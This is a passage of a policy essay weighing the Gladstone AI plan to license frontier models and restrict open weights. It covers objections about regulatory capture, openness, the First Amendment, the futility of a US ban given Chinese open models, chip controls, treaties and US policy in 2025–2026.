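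Officials can evidently review a handful of frontier models without inspecting every company that uses statistics. But the developers of these models cooperated, and they could hold a model back or widen access in stages because they kept the weights. According to Forkast, a trade publication, the review leaves out open-weight models. It therefore provides no evidence that a licensing agency could handle such models.

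### Regulatory capture

AFTF also charges that established companies use regulation to get rid of newer rivals. Economists call this regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues define in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare above public welfare. Some of this can happen without a conspiracy. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year in lawyers, testing and security. A company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends 50%. An agency also needs technical advice, and the people best able to give it often work for the companies it regulates.

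The authors barely answered AFTF's charge of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the plan, considered capture one of the better arguments against regulating AI and complained that they had not addressed it. The Gladstone AI report does warn that burdening "small-scale entities" could curtail innovation, as VentureBeat reported. Jeremie Harris also told VentureBeat that big technology companies were spending billions to lobby for light regulation, which would be strange if they expected strict rules to protect them. But he told GZERO Media that "important elements within frontier labs" would welcome safeguards, which a suspicious reader could take as confirming the charge.

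Mowshowitz thought the rules as written would hurt the major companies, but that those companies would eventually learn to use the rules to their advantage. He was willing to accept that because he thought the alternative was worse, but someone who does not share his estimate of the danger has no reason to accept it.

The charge has more force against a ban on open weights than against the rest of the plan. A cap on training would have restricted OpenAI and Google directly, while a ban on publishing weights would have spared them and removed competitors who give their models away. Wei and colleagues add that capture can weaken safety rules as easily as it can block innovation. If AFTF is right about how agencies behave, Gladstone should also worry that its proposed agency would end up protecting nobody. In the 2026 review, at least, the advantage seems to have gone the other way, since Forkast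 describes a 30-day early-access period for the big closed developers and no equivalent for those who publish their weights.

### What openness is worth

AFTF says that training Llama 2 cost tens of millions of dollars in hardware alone. If Meta pays once and publishes the model, other developers can adapt it without paying that cost again, and a talented engineer can take part without private wealth or a job at a large company. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes much the same case and adds that organisations can save money by using a smaller model when they don't need the best one. NVIDIA has a commercial interest because it sells the chips that such models run on, but there is little dispute about the economics. Edouard Harris called open source "massively positive" and objected only to opening the most powerful models.

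AFTF also argues that public scrutiny makes security flaws far easier to fix. This is well established for ordinary software, where a programmer can read the code, find the mistake and send a correction, but it applies only partly to weights. Nobody can read billions of numbers and spot the dangerous ones, although outside researchers can run experiments on an open model that a closed company might not allow. Repair is harder still, because a corrected version reaches only the people who choose to download it, and an attacker will keep the old one. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, concluded that open weights are no panacea for innovation or accountability. In a later law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openness is a matter of degree, since an AI system has several components. A developer could, for example, publish its training code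 and test results but withhold the weights. This would give outsiders some means of checking its work, but they could not cheaply build on the model.

That compromise does not address AFTF's argument about diversity. The manifesto quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who compared AI systems to the press. If they become the store of all human knowledge, he said, a handful of companies on the American West Coast should not control them. The Gladstone authors did not answer this directly. The best available answer is that anyone could still publish models below the threshold, though how much variety that leaves depends on where the threshold is set. Under the plan's example tiers, little beyond the level of Llama 2 could have been published, but with Mowshowitz's higher thresholds the objection would have lost most of its force in 2024.

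Jeremie Harris also appealed to AFTF's own goals. He told TIME that one of the worst outcomes would be a catastrophe that "completely shuts down AI research for everybody". The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* makes a similar argument about open models, warning that a single major misuse could turn the public against openness altogether. This is a reasonable political forecast, but it is a weak argument on its own. Accepting a definite loss of openness now to avoid a possible loss later is hard to justify unless the catastrophe is likely.

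### Free speech

AFTF calls AI the free speech issue of the decade. The manifesto's main evidence concerns political bias in Google's Gemini. AFTF blames this bias on government policy because a Google paper cites President Biden's executive order on AI. The passage AFTF quotes describes how Google chose outside groups for their expertise, partly in subjects listed in the order. It does not show that government policy caused the bias.

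A better argument rests on the First Amendment. Chau said experts had told him it would protect the code and data of open models, and probably the weights, though he acknowledged more dispute about those. He would oppose a ban either way. If he is right about the law, requiring a licence before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts distrust even more than punishment afterwards.

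The leading case, from the 1990s, concerned Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, Snuffle. The government treated such software as a military item that needed an export licence. Bernstein argued that the rule stopped him from teaching and publishing his academic work. A federal court agreed that his source code, the version that programmers write and read, was speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit excluded object code, the version that a machine runs, from its ruling. Mark and Scher emphasise that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent and that the Supreme Court never took up the question.

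Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, which makes them look more like object code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* notes that no human writes the weights and that leading experts needed months even to begin interpreting those of a medium-sized model. Mark and Scher likewise expect the courts to protect algorithms but not weights.

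Paradis (2024) takes the constitutional problem more seriously, at least for language models. He starts from *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which a Supreme Court majority treated social media companies' selection of posts much like a newspaper's editorial judgment. A developer also makes choices about what its model is trained on and how it answers, and one could argue that publishing the weights communicates those choices to the public. But a ban might survive even if a court accepted this argument. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. Mark and Scher think a licensing system would probably be upheld too if it gave developers adequate procedural protection.

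The Gladstone plan is much more open to objection where it considers blocking publication of efficiency research. Mowshowitz reports that the authors mention work such as FlashAttention, a published method, which people read and discuss, for doing one of a language model's main calculations faster. Mark and Scher regard a ban on releasing such research as a classic prior restraint, lawful only if the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. AFTF's image of officials deciding which formulas people may write down is an exaggeration when applied to weights, but it is fairly close when applied to efficiency research.

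In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) were still exploring whether the First Amendment covers model weights. That year, the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI and was looking for good cases to bring.

### The authors' independence

Some critics criticized the authors instead of the plan, and VentureBeat collected several of their reactions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed out that Edouard Harris had once written with interest about the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI destroys the world in pursuit of a trivial goal. William Falcon, who runs a platform for open-source AI, called the extinction claim silly and said closed AI was more likely to cause extinction.

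Mark Beall's super PAC, Americans for AI Safety, launched on the same day as the plan and gave critics stronger grounds for objecting. The group hoped for a law by the end of 2024, and TIME reported that it did not disclose its funding commitments. Jeremie Harris said that the PAC was entirely independent and that Gladstone had played no part in its timing. He also said that Gladstone had no outside funding and no ties to organisations with a stake in its findings. Beall himself connected the two projects, praising the plan as a great service and adding that "now, the real work begins."

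The shared date suggests that Beall saw a chance for publicity. It is weak evidence that donors shaped the plan, because Gladstone had delivered it to the State Department two weeks earlier. AFTF's later papers emphasize links between AI safety groups and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have funded much work on AI risk. Mowshowitz, who knows the movement well, wrote that Gladstone had no funding from it and no link to it.

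Gladstone did have a financial interest in the plan. It makes money by briefing officials on AI, and TIME noted that the plan recommends heavy government spending on teaching officials about AI. Metzger and Verdon, who sit on AFTF's board, have a stake on the other side because both run AI companies.

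## Whether a US ban could work when other countries publish weights

A federal ban would bind American developers, but people everywhere could still download weights that developers in other countries publish. Alliance for the Future (AFTF) thinks a ban would therefore cost the United States its lead in AI. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies suggested to TIME that it might fail, asking, "Would that just mean that the open source community would move to Europe?" He did agree with the report that open models make the risks harder for policymakers to manage.

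People often treat the two claims as one, but either could be true without the other. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, made both in a 2025 submission to the government, arguing that restricting open models would weaken American competitiveness without doing much to hold back foreign adversaries. If only American companies could build strong open models, a ban would work and might be very expensive. If foreign models were just as good and Americans could use them freely, a ban would achieve nothing, but it would hardly affect most American businesses.

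### The cost to the United States

In its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information*, sent to the Trump administration in March 2025, Alliance for the Future (AFTF) called restrictions on open models "dangerous" if other countries did not have them too. Companies all over the world will build on open models, and if the best ones are Chinese, China gains an industrial advantage. It may also gain influence over opinion, because Chinese models tend to answer sensitive questions in ways the Communist Party accepts. AFTF compared the danger to the one faced by Japan, which largely shut out Western technology in 1603 and could not keep out an American fleet in 1853. The comparison doesn't fit most of the Gladstone plan well, because Japan went without the technology, whereas a company that may not publish its weights can still build the model and sell access to it. The comparison fits the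 plan's cap on training better.

According to Mowshowitz's review, Gladstone AI answered the competitiveness objection by saying that its rules were targeted and would leave most American AI work alone. It accepted that the rules would slow some companies, because a company that gets ahead by leaving the public to bear its risks will lose ground when it has to bear them itself. It also argued that the security requirements would help the United States on balance, since a rival who steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the training without the expense.

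That last point is the strongest, and it applies to open weights too, because publication gives a rival what it would otherwise have to steal. Unlike theft, though, publication also helps American start-ups and universities. The first point depends on the thresholds. Mowshowitz believed that the example thresholds would gravely harm American competitiveness and push development abroad, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. He expected his own, higher thresholds to have almost no effect, except on future models that might be dangerous.

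American companies have since lost their lead in open models without any ban. In March 2025, AFTF wrote only that "some have even argued" that China was dominant. By July 2026, Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, described open weights as an area that China dominates. The best closed models are still American, and a ban on publishing weights would not affect them. AFTF's claim is therefore doubtful if the "lead" means having the most capable models, but more convincing if it means supplying the models that everyone else builds on. Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model. Without American open models, many of them would turn to Chinese ones.

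Another argument is that open weights themselves endanger the American lead. Dean Ball has called them "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models. Even if Ball is right, a US ban on publishing weights would do little for investors, because customers could still switch to a free Chinese model.

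### How far open models trail closed ones

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models. Open models generally trail the best American closed ones, but the gap is narrowing.

Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. The gap may differ in other fields, such as biology.

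The estimate gives a rough idea of what a ban could achieve. Its benefit is the extra time before the public can download a given capability:

time gained = date a foreign developer publishes it − date an American developer would have published it

Suppose that a Chinese company publishes a model with a given level of hacking ability five months after the best closed models reach it, and that an American company would publish an equally capable one after seven months. The Chinese model would already have been public for two months when the ban stopped the American one, so the ban would gain no time. The ban would gain the most time if an American lab wanted to publish its best model on the day it was finished. The institute estimates that stopping that release would delay public access to the model's level of hacking ability by about four to seven months. Harris and colleagues had aimed for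 eighteen months' warning.

A ban might have achieved more in 2024, when Meta was the leading publisher of open weights, but Allen's point about Europe already had some merit. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July that year. The next day the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2, which Mistral said was about as good as Meta's model at programming.

Whatever the average gap between American and foreign models, an American model might be unusually good at something dangerous, such as biological design, and have no foreign equivalent for years. A narrow ban on publishing such a model would be much easier to defend than one based on general ability or training compute. The case for a ban would also be stronger if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, which they are free to do at any time.

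### How much Chinese developers owe to American work

The Chinese models are good evidence that an American ban would now fail, but they may also be evidence that the Gladstone report's concern about publication was justified. In 2024 Mowshowitz wrote that China got almost all of its AI abilities from the United States, through spying, training on the outputs of American models, seeing what was possible, and downloading open weights. If he was right, American openness helped create the competitors that now make a ban futile, and an earlier ban might have slowed them down.

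It is hard to say how much of that help came from weights. Much of the current dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. This requires access to the other model, but not to its weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) says that in October 2026 Anthropic reported attempts to distil its Claude models on an industrial scale, using huge numbers of requests to extract their reasoning. Claude's weights are not published, so a ban on publishing weights would not have prevented this. Anthropic responded with technical defences.

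Published research also leaks knowledge to rivals, and that is probably harder to stop, since engineers carry what they have read from one employer to the next. A Chinese lab that already publishes better open weights has less to learn from American ones. The argument that publishing weights helps rivals was therefore stronger in 2024 than it is now. It would become strong again if American companies regained the lead in open models, as the US government says it wants them to.

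### What American law can reach

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can act against a closed model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

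No developer could obey such an order for a model whose weights are already public. Export controls on open models would have to apply before release, and developers would then need to check who was downloading the weights. Just Security argues that these checks would defeat the purpose of open access and do little about foreign risks or domestic misuse. The Biden administration avoided this problem by exempting published weights when it wrote export controls for the weights of some advanced closed models in January 2025. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

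Khawam thinks export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. The Gladstone report takes a similar view. According to Mowshowitz, it holds that controls on distributing or using open models do not work, and that the only way to contain a model is not to publish it. Because foreign developers can ignore an American ban, the report relies on chip controls and a treaty to restrain them.

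### Chips, a treaty and China

In a passage of the Gladstone report that TIME quoted, Harris and colleagues wrote that regulating the spread of AI hardware might be the "most important requirement" for long-term safety. They suggested granting export licences only for chips with built-in technology that could reveal whether someone was using them for a large training run. They also proposed a supply-chain control regime with American allies, but warned that overly strict controls would encourage other countries to build their own chip industries, and the United States would then lose its influence over the supply.

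Chip controls can delay a rival, but the Gladstone report acknowledges that better algorithms shorten the delay. Suppose controls leave a country with a tenth of the computing power needed to match a leading model. It can match that model once algorithms are ten times as efficient. If efficiency doubles every year, that takes about 3.3 years (the base-2 logarithm of 10). If it doubles every four months, it takes about thirteen months. The country also has to learn the new methods or discover them itself, which is why the report considers blocking the publication of efficiency research.

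A treaty would deal with the problem more directly. Harris and colleagues proposed one under which cloud companies would report large training runs and a new international agency would use hardware tracking to help find hidden ones. If China accepted the same limits as the United States, an American ban would no longer simply give Chinese developers an advantage. Harris and colleagues conceded that nobody yet knew how to verify such an agreement reliably.

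Mowshowitz supported the aim but asked why China would sign. He found nothing in the plan about what China would want in return or what the allies would do if it refused. He summed up the supply-chain regime as AI "for me (and my friends) but not for thee". Low thresholds would make agreement harder, because every country would have to give up more. With low thresholds, the allies also could not stay so far ahead that China's consent did not matter, unless they could cut off almost all of its chip supply.

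*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a coalition that the United States and China would lead together. China would help write the rules, which is a better offer than joining a system its rival designed. It would still have to believe the danger is great enough to justify giving up its own progress.

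AFTF does not want the United States to sign any AI treaties, and wants it to leave existing ones that conflict with American policy. It fears that foreign regulators would hamper American companies while some competitors carried on regardless. That could happen under a badly enforced treaty. But opposing treaties is awkward for AFTF, because it complains that a national ban would not bind other countries, and a treaty is the obvious way to bind them. Lawfare has published a more general challenge to the claim that the United States should not regulate AI because China will not. In 2024, Mowshowitz made the related point that China already restricts its own citizens and companies far more heavily than the United States does.

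### US policy in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has moved away from the Gladstone proposal. In July 2024, officials found too little evidence to restrict open weights. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), went further. According to R Street, a free-market think tank, the plan lets developers choose between open and closed models and says the government should "create a supportive environment for open models". It also recommends better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. Four months earlier, AFTF had asked the government to actively encourage open models, but so had others, and its influence on the plan is unclear.

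The dispute returned in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that officials were considering cybersecurity warnings, limits on government purchasing and other ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The Commerce Department had earlier looked at adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

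The measures officials were considering in 2026 would restrict which models Americans may use, whereas Gladstone wanted to restrict what Americans publish. Keeping Chinese models out of American offices might protect sensitive data and American sales, but it would not stop a criminal in another country from downloading Kimi.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter on American leadership in open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the first list. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. The letter admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that premature restrictions would drive innovation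 overseas.

Zhou reported that by mid-October the administration had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List. Lobbying continued, and in early December Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had appealed to Congress, stressing that open models lower the cost of AI.

Members of Congress have proposed regulating the strongest models without banning open ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The three Llama models that Gladstone's example tiers would have sorted all fall below that line. Developers of models above it would have to publish a report on each model's risks, and the largest developers would also need outside audits. The bill gives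 releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to explain how they secure "nonpublic" weights, which implies that some weights may be public.

One clause of the bill bears on the futility argument. The bill does not count it as a catastrophic risk when a model gives out information that people could easily find from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. An American developer could not claim this exemption by showing that a Chinese model gives the same answers. This prevents developers from using earlier releases to justify new ones, but it may also penalise an American company for information that anyone can already get.

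The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with criminal penalties for wilful violations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Like the emergency powers in the Gladstone plan, a suspension order could not recall copies of an open model. It is doubtful that an order could reach a Chinese developer with no American staff or assets. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

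Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in August that the administration's voluntary review would exempt open models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). Open models might face the review later if their abilities increased sharply, according to a summary of American press reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026).

This nearly reverses the Gladstone plan, because the government examines closed models, which a company can still withdraw, and exempts open models, which nobody can recall. The exemption makes some sense while open models are months behind, because officials will usually have seen a closed model with similar abilities first. A Tech Policy Press article that month took a middle position, arguing that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable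 risks. Such a rule could not bind Moonshot in Beijing, but it could require an American company to reduce those risks before publishing a model that no foreign developer had yet matched.
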